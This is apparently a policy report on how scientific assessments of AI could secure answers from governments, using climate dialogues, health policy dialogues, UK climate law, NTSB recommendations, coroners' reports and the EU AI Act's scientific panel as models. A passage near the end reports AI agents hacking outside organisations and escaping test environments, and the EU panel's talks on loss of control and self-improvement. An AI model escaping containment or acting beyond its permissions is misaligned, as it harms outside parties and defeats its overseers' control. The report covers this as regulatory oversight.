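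The rival explanation is that the 1.5°C goal came mainly from political pressure. Small island states had demanded it since at least 2009, and more than 100 countries supported it by the time of the Paris conference, where a coalition of rich and poor countries pressed for it. *Taking Science by Surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) argues that the goal caught much of the research community unprepared. Few researchers had studied how the world could stay within 1.5°C, and the IPCC wrote its special report on the subject only afterwards, at the governments' request. If science had been the main reason for the goal, the research would probably have come first.

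These accounts are compatible. The demand for 1.5°C came before the dialogue and was one of the reasons for holding the review. But the dialogue still achieved more than most scientific exchanges do. It probably made 2°C harder to defend as safe, and it gave vulnerable countries an official document to cite in the negotiations.

The dialogue also had an advantage that the UN Panel could not gain through better design. The delegates were preparing a specific decision with a set date, and many were professional climate negotiators. A question about the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C mattered because governments would soon have to choose. The nearest equivalent for AI is the coming review of the Global Digital Compact, which does not depend on any single number.

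### A minister answers at the India summit

People connected to the *International AI Safety Report* held a discussion with a government minister at the AI summit in India on 20 February 2026, 17 days after the report's second edition came out. Digital Watch, an observatory of digital policy, published the transcript as *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Despite the title, Josephine Teo of Singapore was the only minister who took part. The other speakers were Bengio, two of the report's senior advisers (the moderator Lee Tiedrich and the sociologist Alondra Nelson), and Adam Beaumont, who directs Britain's AI Security Institute. The hour-long session had time for only one question from the audience, which was about national sovereignty.

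The session was a friendly conversation among people who mostly agreed, so it was a poor test of the report. It was better than the UN sessions in one way, because the moderator, Tiedrich, questioned the minister, Teo, about how a government turns this science into tools that people can use.

Teo answered by comparing Singapore's position on AI to its position on aviation. The country makes no aircraft, but it can't run a major airport without caring how others build and maintain them. She pointed to a law from the previous year that requires online services to remove AI-generated images that harm women and children once they are notified of them. Bengio had just called AI agents the most important change since the first edition, and Teo said that her government was experimenting with agents and considering how much freedom to grant them. She expected systems of several interacting agents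 to feature prominently when Singapore updated its priorities for safety research.

She also named problems she had not solved. Badly aimed rules could slow innovation and give citizens a false sense of protection. She did not know whether watermarks were the right way to identify AI-generated content. An assessment could investigate these problems, and scientists learn more from hearing about them than from another assurance that a government values safety.

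Her remarks were not a structured response, because she replied to a moderator rather than to a list of findings, and she committed Singapore to very little that was new. But they were much closer to one than most of the speeches in Geneva, because she spoke several times and someone else had chosen the subject.

Bengio then identified a gap between scientific reports and political decisions. He suggested that scientists, including economists and social scientists, could give policymakers a set of reasonable options, among them doing nothing, and explain the likely consequences of each without recommending one. This takes preparation and knowledge of the particular country, so neither a report nor an hour of questions does it well.

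### What makes delegates ask

Four differences between these sessions seem to matter most, although a handful of cases cannot prove it.

Delegates need the text early enough to consult colleagues before the session. At the climate dialogue, they could question authors about published chapters. In New York they had no report, and in Geneva they had received one five days earlier. A month would let a ministry pass each chapter to the person who understands it. Sessions also need enough time for questions. In India the text had been available for more than two weeks, but the audience could ask only one question because the organisers had reserved so little time.

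Sessions on narrow subjects are better for both governments and scientists. The June session covered everything in the report, and the questions ranged from patents to the attitudes of different generations. Governments can't send the right expert to a meeting that broad, nor can two co-chairs be experts on all of it. A session on AI and jobs could bring together labour ministries and the Panel's economists. Teo gave another reason for narrowing the agenda. She said her fellow ministers in Southeast Asia were angry about harmful AI-generated images, and she feared losing their attention if the talk became too theoretical. It would be sensible to let governments choose some of the subjects and the Panel choose the others.

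People have more reason to take a meeting seriously if they know a second one will follow. If Algeria knew it could ask again in three months, its unanswered question would matter less, and the co-chairs would know they could not avoid it for long. The Philippines asked in June for regular sessions of this kind. Resolution 79/325 already allows two a year, so the Assembly could hold one while the Panel is planning its next report and another a month after publication, without negotiating a new mandate.

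Besides dealing with the overflow, written answers would make it clearer who holds each view. In June, Bengio introduced his reply on underrated risks as his own opinion, and Ressa said she was speaking for herself on the spread of falsehoods. They were right to say so, but a delegate taking notes could easily have attributed both views to all 40 members. In writing, the Panel could separate what its members agree on from what one of them believes, cite the evidence and say plainly when a question falls outside its mandate. Any government could then use the answers, including governments that never got to speak.

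## Evidence briefs and policy dialogues in health, and how they were evaluated

Health officials and researchers use a format for discussing evidence that involves far fewer people than the UN's sessions. A team writes a short paper, called an evidence brief or policy brief, about one problem and several ways of dealing with it. In a policy dialogue, perhaps 20 people who would have to decide on a policy, carry it out or be affected by it then discuss the paper in private for up to a day. John Lavis, a health policy researcher at McMaster University in Canada, and his colleagues published guides to both steps in 2009. Many of the national teams that use them belong to the Evidence-Informed Policy Networks, which the World Health Organization (WHO) sponsors.

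The meeting is called a policy dialogue, though many researchers call it a deliberative or stakeholder dialogue. Robert, Rajan and colleagues (2020) found in *Policy dialogue as a collaborative tool for multistakeholder health governance* that "policy dialogue" remains a catch-all term, so a ministry that announces one may be planning something quite different from what Lavis described.

### A brief that starts from a problem

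Work on an evidence brief starts with a problem that at least some of the people involved already consider urgent and then moves to finding research on it, whereas most research summaries start from the existing studies. Lavis, Permanand and colleagues (2009), in *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 13*, give the example of a highly effective malaria treatment that too few patients in sub-Saharan Africa were getting.

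The writers first explain why the problem exists. The new treatment cured more people than the old drugs but cost much more, and patients often preferred what they knew. In many countries, official guidelines did not fully support it, and community health workers were often not allowed to prescribe it. The brief then sets out three options:

- let community health workers test for malaria and prescribe the treatment, with training, supervision and payments for reaching a target
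- subsidise part of the cost of tests and treatment in private clinics and shops, where many city dwellers get their care
- restrict imports of other malaria drugs, penalise sellers of counterfeits and make the new treatment the official first choice

For each option, the writers describe the likely benefits, harms and costs, how uncertain these are, how the option worked elsewhere and what those affected think of it. They end with the obstacles to carrying it out. Here, patients and health workers were used to the old drugs, so the writers added research on mass media campaigns and on changing how doctors prescribe.

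The brief does not recommend any of the options. A recommendation would depend on the writers' values, and the format is based on the view that the dialogue participants' values matter more. A recommendation could also embarrass a minister who cannot afford the option or get it through parliament.

An evidence brief commonly has one page of main messages, a three-page summary and a 25-page report. At least one policymaker, one researcher and one other person with a stake in the issue should review the draft to check that it is useful as well as correct. Writers can finish a brief in weeks or a few months because they rely mostly on systematic reviews, in which other researchers have already searched for and assessed the studies on a question.

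### The rules of the dialogue

*SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 14* (Lavis, Boyko and colleagues, 2009) is a guide to the meeting itself. Organisers first list everyone with a part in the decision: politicians and civil servants, managers of hospitals and districts, professional and patient groups, industry associations and researchers. From each group, they choose people who can represent it, will listen to the other participants and can push for action afterwards. The guide suggests 15 to 20 participants, or sometimes twice as many. A dialogue on malaria treatment in Burkina Faso had 38 participants, and one in Cameroon had almost twice as many, who split into four working groups for each round of discussion.

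Everyone receives the brief before the meeting. The organisers informally remind participants of a few points before the rounds on the problem, the options and the obstacles. Nobody presents the brief formally, because that might suggest that research matters more than the participants' own experience. In the last round, participants discuss who could do what, which the brief leaves to them. In Geneva, by contrast, presentations took up the UN Panel's whole hour.

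A neutral facilitator keeps the discussion on the subject, corrects misreadings of the evidence and stops senior people from dominating. Participants follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. They don't have to reach consensus, because few officials could commit a ministry after a single meeting and representatives of other organisations usually have to consult their colleagues first. Organisers still welcome agreement if it emerges.

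Some organisers also want dialogues to produce recommendations or joint decisions. *A deliberative dialogue as a knowledge translation strategy on road traffic injuries* describes a 2015 road safety workshop in Burkina Faso where researchers asked participants to develop recommendations and an action plan. *Policy options for a pan-Canadian mental health and substance use health workforce* describes reaching a joint decision or recommendation as part of the purpose of deliberation.

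After the meeting, the organisers circulate the brief and a summary of the main points that leaves out participants' names. McMaster's forum also offers personal briefings to important groups, sends out new systematic reviews for a year and plans to ask participants after six months what they have done.

These rules encourage people to speak frankly, but they also keep outsiders from learning which ministry accepted which finding, so the meeting cannot produce a structured response. The simplest solution is to keep the discussion confidential and ask each organisation for a signed reply some weeks later. One expert interviewed by Rubinelli, Mesa-Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *From evidence to action*, already does part of this by ending dialogues with a two-to-four-page report that lists who has promised to do what.

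Organisers can also bias a dialogue before it starts. Lavis and colleagues warn that if everyone must agree on which problem to discuss, people who want to avoid change can block awkward topics. The choice of participants and facilitator can also favour those who want to avoid change.

### What participants in six African countries thought

The largest evaluation is by Moat, Lavis and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence briefs and deliberative dialogues*. Between 2009 and 2013, they sent questionnaires to 530 people in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia, who had received briefs on 17 issues such as maternal deaths, malaria and keeping health workers in rural areas. The response rate was 57% for both questionnaires, one on the briefs and one on the dialogues. About half of the respondents were policymakers.

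Participants rated how well the briefs and dialogues achieved their purpose on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the briefs an average of 6.3 and the dialogues 6.4. They rated almost every feature of both at 6 or higher. The lowest-rated feature of the briefs was that they made no recommendations (5.5), and the lowest-rated feature of the dialogues was that they did not aim for consensus (5.9). Policymakers rated these two features slightly lower than researchers did, but the differences could have been due to chance.

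The respondents also said they would act on what they had learned. Policymakers' average scores for expecting, wanting and intending to use this kind of evidence were between 6.3 and 6.4. Moat and colleagues asked about intentions because, according to a well-known psychological theory, intentions come immediately before behaviour.

Scores this high are hard to interpret. Participants filled in the second questionnaire before they left the room, and the teams that ran the local programmes collected it, so some may have given high scores out of politeness. People who disliked the briefs may have been among the 43% who did not reply. The briefs and dialogues also differed widely in ways the scores do not reflect. Only half of the dialogues included a discussion of who might do what, the part most directly concerned with action, and only about half of the briefs dealt with the quality of the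 research or went through the recommended kind of review.

The result on recommendations matters for the dispute between India and other developing countries over what the UN Panel should write. Policymakers rated the absence of recommendations at 5.3, which is on the helpful side of the scale, but not strongly so. However, the briefs they rated compared several options, so the study gives little support to a report that contains neither recommendations nor a comparison of options.

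Two smaller publications report similar findings, but only one seems to add new evidence. *Initiatives supporting evidence informed health system policymaking in Cameroon and Uganda* reports the same complaint about missing recommendations from 99 readers in Cameroon and 66 in Uganda. Moat and colleagues had exactly as many respondents in each country, so these are almost certainly the same responses. The survey in *Evidence synthesis to policy*, from the Eastern Mediterranean, looks independent. Fewer than 30 people answered each of its questionnaires, and they also gave relatively low marks to the lack of recommendations and of consensus.

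### Less enthusiasm in Canada

Participants in Canada rated dialogues less favourably. Lavis, Boyko and Gauvin (2014), in *Evaluating deliberative dialogues focussed on healthy public policy*, surveyed the 31 participants of three one-day dialogues on obesity, and 29 replied. The table compares average scores out of 7.

| Feature | Africa, all | Africa, policymakers | Canada, all | Canada, policymakers |
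|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled facilitator | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Off-the-record discussion | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Brief sent out beforehand | 6.3 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Fair representation | 6.4 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| No attempt at consensus | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

There were only nine Canadian policymakers, so their averages could easily have been different. Still, they were clearly unhappy about who attended, and the feature they liked most was not having to reach consensus, which policymakers in Africa liked least. Organisers should probably ask participants before the meeting whether they want to work toward an agreement.

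This study also surveyed the participants again six months later. The average score for the dialogue as a whole fell from 5.3 to 4.2, but only 14 people replied and the drop was not statistically significant. Some wrote that they had worked more closely with other organisations or felt better informed. In eight comments, participants said they knew of no action by anyone. Lavis and colleagues concluded that many participants had used this kind of evidence within six months. That seems generous, since only two comments described using evidence in a new way.

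"Use" can also refer to minor actions. *Moving knowledge about family violence into public health policy and practice* describes a Canadian dialogue after which participants rated their intention to use the research at 5.5 out of 7. Three said they had already used something they had learned. One had changed how he or she spoke to journalists and another had passed the documents on to staff, neither of which is a change of policy.

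### Cases in which policy changed

The dialogue in Burkina Faso in May 2008 has one of the clearest results. According to Lavis and colleagues, it directly informed the government's successful application for money from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. They do not describe how they traced the influence, and the government might have won the money anyway. But it had an application to write, so it had a specific use for the participants' ideas.

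*Applying knowledge translation tools to inform policy* lists many steps that participants took in the six months after a dialogue in Lebanon on bringing mental health care into ordinary clinics. The health ministry had already set this goal, and the brief and dialogue helped the ministry work out how to achieve it.

Dialogues on serious infections in newborn babies led to changes in national guidelines. WHO had issued a guideline for treating these babies near home when their families cannot reach a hospital. *A multi-country implementation research initiative to jump-start scale-up of outpatient management* reports that India added to its national guidelines in 2017 after an extensive policy dialogue. Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Nigeria and Malawi changed theirs after trying out the treatment locally. These dialogues were looser than the format Lavis described, and participants made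 decisions in them. They also started from a treatment WHO already recommended, and the local trials probably persuaded many doubters.

In all three cases, the government already wanted to act or had a specific decision to make. Dialogues can still help in that situation, because a government that has chosen a goal can pursue it badly. But these cases suggest that dialogues are better at improving a decision that is already coming than at persuading a government to make one. *Shaping Policy on Chronic Diseases through National Policy Dialogs in CHRODIS PLUS*, on a series of European dialogues, similarly cautions that one meeting cannot be expected to change a law on its own.

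Some effects take years to appear. Mulvale, McRae and Milicic (2017), in *Teasing apart “the tangled web” of influence of policy dialogues*, interviewed participants four years after a series of Canadian events on paying for health care. People remembered meeting opponents they would normally face across a negotiating table, and learning which ideas had support. One former policymaker thought large events were good for spreading ideas, but said the discussions that had mattered for decisions were often very small and confidential. The sample was only ten policymakers and other participants, plus five researchers who had presented at the events, and people who found an event worthwhile may be more willing to talk about it.

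### Few comparisons

Knowing what a dialogue achieved requires knowing what would have happened without it. *Lessons learned from descriptions and evaluations of knowledge translation platforms* (Partridge, Mansilla and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 38 studies of the organisations that run briefs and dialogues in low- and middle-income countries. Ten reported direct effects on policymaking, but often without specifying how many decisions had changed or in what way. None of the studies that tried to measure results had a control group or a before-and-after comparison, and their average quality score was 1.3 out of 5.

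Lavis is an author of this review, the guides and both surveys. The reviewers kept colleagues who run such programmes out of several important steps, and they did not rate the quality of the evidence highly. It would still be better if more of the evaluations came from people with no stake in the format.

Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2018), in *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?*, screened about 10,000 publications and found six randomised trials of written summaries, but the trials were too different to combine. In one, 291 legislators, legislative staff and officials each received one of four briefs on breast cancer screening. The briefs used either statistics or a personal story, and either state or local figures. The researchers asked how clear and believable the briefs were, but did not measure whether anyone used them.

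Another of the six trials, by Dobbins and colleagues, came closer to measuring decisions. It divided 108 Canadian public health departments into three groups. The first had access to an online collection of research, the second also received emails with reviews on preventing childhood obesity, and the third received both, plus help from a specialist who found and explained research for them. According to *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health*, none of this significantly changed how far the departments said they relied on evidence overall. But the departments that received the emails without a specialist did introduce more of the relevant policies and programmes, while those with a specialist did not. This could be chance, since the trial made several comparisons, but it is a reason not to assume that more personal contact always works better.

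It also shows that researchers can randomise whole government departments. If 40 ministries wanted a dialogue on AI and the organisers had money for only 20 in the first year, they could choose the 20 by lot and compare the two groups' decisions at the end of that year. This would cost little more than holding the dialogues, and we would learn more from it than from another questionnaire given to participants as they leave.

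### Using the format for AI

The 163 delegations that came to Geneva would be too many for a policy dialogue. But an earlier health dialogue brought together people from 20 low- and middle-income countries, and they liked the same features as participants in national meetings did. A regional dialogue on AI is therefore plausible, though most dialogues should probably each involve a single country, where the participants share a legal system and a budget. The UN Panel could write the parts of a brief that are the same everywhere, perhaps as one of its thematic briefs, and a national team could add local facts, costs and obstacles. Small countries could share such a team.

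The shortage of evidence is a harder problem. The malaria brief had 28 systematic reviews to draw on about ways of organising, paying for and introducing the treatment, and another six on the drugs themselves. For AI, the UN Panel lists the effects of governance instruments among the questions it cannot yet answer. A brief on licensing the most capable models would therefore have to rely mostly on argument in its "benefits" and "harms" sections.

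*Developing a rapid-response program for health system decision-makers in Canada* describes a variant of the evidence brief, called an "issue brief", for topics on which nobody has yet reviewed the evidence. Its writers can use analytical frameworks to structure the discussion. For AI, they could ask how each option would turn out if progress were slow or fast, and what early sign would show that it was failing. An AI brief would depend more on its writers' assumptions than a malaria brief does, so critics with different expectations should review the draft. The writers would also need to update it more often than a health brief.

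Some AI questions are much closer to ordinary health policy because researchers can test a diagnostic tool in clinics or a tutoring program in schools, as they did with mathematics students in Türkiye. These would be good subjects for a first attempt. But organisers who covered only these subjects would leave out the risks that are hardest to test and possibly the most serious.

AI companies are the participants least familiar from the health dialogues. They own the technology, hold much of the evidence about its safety and would bear the cost of many of the options. The Canadian obesity dialogues faced a milder version of this problem, since they dealt with rules on television advertising, food labels and school food. One participant suggested afterwards that the organisers should perhaps have invited the private sector. Leaving companies out may make a discussion easier, but with AI it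 would also exclude many of the people who know how the systems work.

When companies take part, confidentiality may allow an engineer to admit that a safety test is weak, but it also allows a lobbyist to argue against a rule without the public finding out. Organisers could publish the names and interests of everyone present and keep only their remarks private, instead of applying the Chatham House Rule in full.

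Some of the experts who spoke to Rubinelli and colleagues require participants in policy dialogues to declare conflicts of interest in writing, while others rely on openness without forms. Several invite people as individuals, which reduces bargaining, though one expert warned that this can hide limits their employers will impose later. An AI engineer who speaks only for herself cannot commit her company, so the company would still have to answer separately. Another expert recommended paying practitioners who lose income by attending, or at least covering their travel. In a dialogue on AI, a freelance translator whose work AI is changing may lose a day's pay by attending, while a company's policy staff would still receive their full salary.

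## Rules that oblige an authority to answer

Some laws create a duty to respond, which requires an authority to answer a finding or recommendation, usually by a deadline and with reasons. The authority may still refuse to act, but it must say so. Without this duty, a health ministry can take part in a policy dialogue and never tell the organisers what it decided.

A rule that obliges an authority to answer has to specify who must answer, how long they have, whether they must justify a refusal, who publishes the answer and what happens if none arrives. British climate law, American transport law and the law on coroners in England and Wales each handle these points differently. The EU has since given a panel of AI scientists the power to send its regulator a formal warning, which the regulator must process within two weeks.

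### Climate policy in Britain

The Climate Change Act of 2008 limits Britain's greenhouse gas emissions and created an independent Climate Change Committee to advise the government on these limits and check its progress. Under section 36 of the Act, *Reports on progress*, the Committee must report every year to Parliament and the devolved legislatures on how much progress the country has made, how much more it needs to make and whether it is likely to meet its targets.

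Section 37, *Response to Committee's reports on progress*, requires the minister to lay before Parliament "a response to the points raised" by 15 October of the same year, after consulting the devolved governments on a draft. "Points" covers criticism as well as recommendations, but the minister does not have to accept or reject each one, justify a refusal or set dates for action. The section sets no penalty for failing to respond, and it lets the minister extend the deadline by an order that stands unless Parliament votes it down. In Northern Ireland's own climate law, *Response to progress reports* gives the department a looser deadline of six months from the day it receives a report.

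The government's online collection, *Government responses to the Committee on Climate Change (CCC) annual progress reports* (2016), has a response for every year from 2020 to 2025, but the timing is less reliable. The reply to the 2022 report came out on 30 March 2023, and the 2025 reply went online on 29 October. Because ministers can extend the deadline, a late reply is not necessarily unlawful.

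The 2024 reply was two months late and came from a new government. In a letter to the chair of a House of Lords committee, *Government Response to the Climate Change Committee's 2024 Progress Report to Parliament*, Energy Secretary Ed Miliband (2024) said the reply highlighted his government's achievements in its first five months. The duty to reply belongs to the office, so he had to answer a report that largely judged his predecessors. That is an advantage over a minister's personal promise, which usually lapses when the minister leaves. But because the report was largely about his predecessors, it was also easy for him to fill the reply with new plans.

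A legal duty to reply does not ensure action, as the exchange in 2019 shows. That July, the Committee reported that the government had fully delivered only one of the 25 main policies it had asked for a year earlier. The government replied on 15 October, the last day the law allowed. The Committee's chief executive, Chris Stark, responded the same day that the government had "a plan for a plan", according to *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report* (2019), from the Committee on Climate Change, as it was then called. He noted that 110 days had passed since Britain's target of net zero emissions became law, and that only 13 months remained before a major UN climate conference.

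The first reply under the Act went better. The Committee on Climate Change had called for a "step change" in October 2009, and on 14 January, one day before the deadline for the reply, it issued *CCC welcomes new Government commitments to reduce emissions* (2010). The fixed date may have helped officials finish decisions that would otherwise have dragged on, although a government can also save up announcements it would have made anyway.

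Britain's emissions have roughly halved since 1990, but it is very hard to say how much of that is due to these arrangements. The largest single reason is that Britain stopped burning coal for electricity, which had several causes.

### Transport accidents in the United States

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air, sea, road, rail and pipeline accidents. It can recommend changes and argue for them but cannot order them, as it tells recipients in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*.

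Section 1135 of title 49 of the US Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to give a formal written response to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days. According to a summary of the law in PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*, the response must say whether the Secretary will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The Secretary must include a proposed timetable when adopting a recommendation and give reasons when refusing one. The Board makes the recommendations and the replies public.

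The Secretary has to choose one of three answers for each recommendation. The British climate law is much less exact, because a minister who answers "the points raised" can write at length without clearly refusing anything.

The duty covers only the Secretary. The Board also writes to airlines, manufacturers, state governments and trade associations, and asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent.

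The Board then grades the responses it receives. A new recommendation has the status "Open—Await Response" until the Board has enough information to judge whether the recipient's completed or planned actions meet it. If the plans are good enough, the status becomes "Open—Acceptable Response", and the Board closes the recommendation when the recipient has finished the work. The Board can also accept a different solution to the same problem, or close the recommendation with the grade "Unacceptable Action". These grades distinguish promised work from completed work, which most records of international meetings do not.

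The Secretary must also report on the handling of certain recommendations, and two congressional committees must be told if the report does not arrive, according to FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*. Once it arrives, the Board has 90 days to send its own comments to the Secretary and the committees. Even so, in 2002 Congress passed a provision, reproduced by govinfo, telling the Secretary and the government's pipeline safety officials to "fully comply" with section 1135 and answer the Board in good time. Legislators do not usually tell officials to obey a law already in force, so some replies had presumably been slow.

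The Board has for years reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. That is a very high rate for a body that cannot give orders, but the Board chooses what to recommend and decides which actions are acceptable. Some recipients, facing lawsuits after a fatal accident, would have made the changes anyway.

Political will also matters. The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012) reports that the department completed more of the Board's recommendations in 2010 than in the previous five years. The duty to reply within 90 days had not changed, so something else must have caused the increase. The department credited the Secretary's commitment to safety, though press releases usually credit an agency's leaders.

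A percentage also counts a new warning label the same as a new braking system. Around 1970, after a fatal collision between two commuter trains in Connecticut, the Board began calling for technology that automatically stops a train before it hits another. Congress made such technology compulsory on many lines in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. The Board's persistence kept the proposal under discussion for almost four decades, but it took a law to get the equipment installed.

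### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

A coroner investigates deaths that were violent, unnatural or unexplained. If the investigation reveals a risk of other deaths, which need not resemble the first, the coroner must send a report to someone who can reduce that risk. This was optional until an act of 2009 made it a duty, according to the Chief Coroner's *Reports to prevent future deaths (PFDs)*. Coroners sent 550 such reports in 2023, 132 more than in 2022, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

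A coroner's report can go to a hospital, a prison, a minister or a private company. In 2022, one coroner wrote to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snapchat and Twitter about the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old. Recommendation algorithms had shown her large amounts of material about self-harm. Because the coroner names the recipient of each report, the law does not need to list everyone who might have to answer. This could suit AI, where it is often unclear in advance which office or company a finding will concern.

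The part of the coroners' regulations headed *Action to prevent other deaths* gives the recipient of a coroner's report 56 days to reply. The reply must describe what the recipient or someone else has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why nobody proposes to act. The coroner can grant more time, even if the recipient asks after the deadline.

The coroner raises concerns and says that someone should act, but leaves the choice of action to the recipient. This matters for the UN Panel, whose reports must be "non-prescriptive", because it suggests that a body can have a right to an answer without prescribing policy.

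Some replies evidently avoid the coroner's concerns. In April 2026, the judiciary issued a template, *Responses to a Report to Prevent Future Death* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), to make sure that replies address those concerns "directly and transparently". Recipients can ignore the template, because it does not restrict how they word their reply.

Recipients who do not reply face embarrassment but no fine. The Chief Coroner, who leads the coroners of England and Wales, describes a failure to reply as a "badge of dishonour", according to *Avoiding the ‘badge of dishonour’*, an article by the law firm Hill Dickinson. The Chief Coroner has also published a list of organisations that had not replied. Mills & Reeve noted that 16 of the 36 organisations listed worked in health and care, including regulators and professional bodies.

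This was the Chief Coroner's first such list, but the government had published one before. Since 2008, recipients have had to answer within 56 days, and the Ministry of Justice's *Summary of Rule 43 reports and responses* for the six months to March 2013 has an annex naming those who had not. Neither list gives a response rate, and dividing 36 by 550 would not produce a meaningful one, because one report may have several recipients and one organisation may owe several replies.

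The bigger weakness is that nobody grades the replies or checks that the promised work happens. A coroner has no power to enforce a reply and soon has other deaths to investigate. After a fire in 2009 killed six people at Lakanal House, a London tower block, the coroner wrote to the government in March 2013 about its guidance on fire safety in buildings, including how fire spreads over outside walls. The minister answered in May and promised a review that would lead to new guidance in 2016 or 2017. The reply satisfied the regulations because it was on time, described an action and gave a date. The government had still not published the guidance in June 2017, when fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower and killed 72 people.

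### Sixty scientists and the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act also gives a panel of scientists a formal route to a decision-maker. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, and its *AI Scientific Panel* lists them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Most members work at universities, and others come from independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector.

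The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. Members serve for two years in a personal capacity. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. At least four fifths must come from the EU or the closely associated countries of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which leaves some room for people from elsewhere, such as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian.

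The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

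An alert must contain a contact point at the company, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant. It does not have to propose a remedy. A simple majority of the members must support it, which means 31 votes on a full panel.

"Reason to suspect" is a much lower bar than the agreed findings of a consensus report. The lower bar makes sense because a model may have been in use for a year by the time researchers have established a danger. But a suspicion still needs some basis, and the companies have most of the information. A panel member in charge of a task can request a company's documents if a third of the panel supports the request, the AI Office agrees, and the Commission issues it. Only that member and two helpers may read the documents, so the other 57 panel members might have to vote on an alert without having seen its most important evidence.

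### Two weeks, and no reasons

Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the AI Office must evaluate it and decide whether to use its powers. If the Office asks the panel for more information, the alert no longer counts as complete until the panel supplies it, so the process can take longer. Before acting, the Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

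The Office does not have to tell the panel why it closes an alert, although an alert is the most serious message the panel can send. The regulation does require reasons when the Office refuses a request for company documents or refuses a national authority that wants the panel's help. The regulation does not clearly require anyone to publish an alert. The Commission must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but it could argue that an alert is neither.

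The alert therefore creates less than a full duty to respond. The Office must decide quickly, but the public may never see its decision, and the panel may learn only that the file is closed.

If the Office does act, the Commission has much stronger powers than any of the older systems offers:

- It can demand documents and information from the company, and fine it for incorrect or misleading answers.
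- It can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint members of the panel to help.
- It can ask the company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

The Act specifically links alerts to the evaluation of models for systemic risk. The Commission can ask for measures against a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission is not obliged to take any of these steps, since the Act uses "may" throughout.

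EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give organisations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendments did not suspend or delay the obligations for general-purpose models. The amendments also did not change the grounds for an alert or the powers that follow it.

But elsewhere the lawmakers did add a duty to respond. A national authority that suspects a company of breaking the rules can now ask the AI Office to examine certain AI systems. Within four months, the Office must either say that it intends to use its powers or explain why not. The lawmakers could have given the panel the same right to an answer by adding one more sentence.

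### Questions to two companies, but no known alert

In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year before it gained its full powers, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. The panel did not exist for the first ten months of that year, so nobody could send an alert.

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. By October, the EU was looking into AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

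The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about the loss of control in these incidents. It also discussed whether people can still monitor new models and whether AI systems could soon improve themselves. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result.

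That account, from 25 November, mentions no qualified alert, and no other public sign of one had appeared by early December. The panel could still have sent one, because the Commission might not have to publish it. More likely, the panel did not need to, since an alert serves to get the AI Office's attention and the Office was already investigating.

The informal route got the scientists' questions to the companies quickly, within about six weeks. But the public cannot tell which questions came from the panel, or whether the Office left any out. An alert would have required a majority of the panel to state in writing how dangerous the incidents were, and the Office to decide within two weeks whether it had the power to act.

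The panel may still want to issue an alert. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking EU leaders to follow up the requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter's signatories include three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If the companies' answers are poor and the Office hesitates, the panel could use an alert to raise the matter formally.

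### Is a reply worth having if nothing changes?

Sceptics can say that duties like these mostly produce paperwork. Officials learn to write replies that welcome the report, list existing policies and promise a review. The Lakanal House reply is the worst example, and the British government's record in 2019 also supports this view. A duty can also do harm if it takes scarce experts away from the problem, or if a panel starts choosing recommendations it expects the government to accept.

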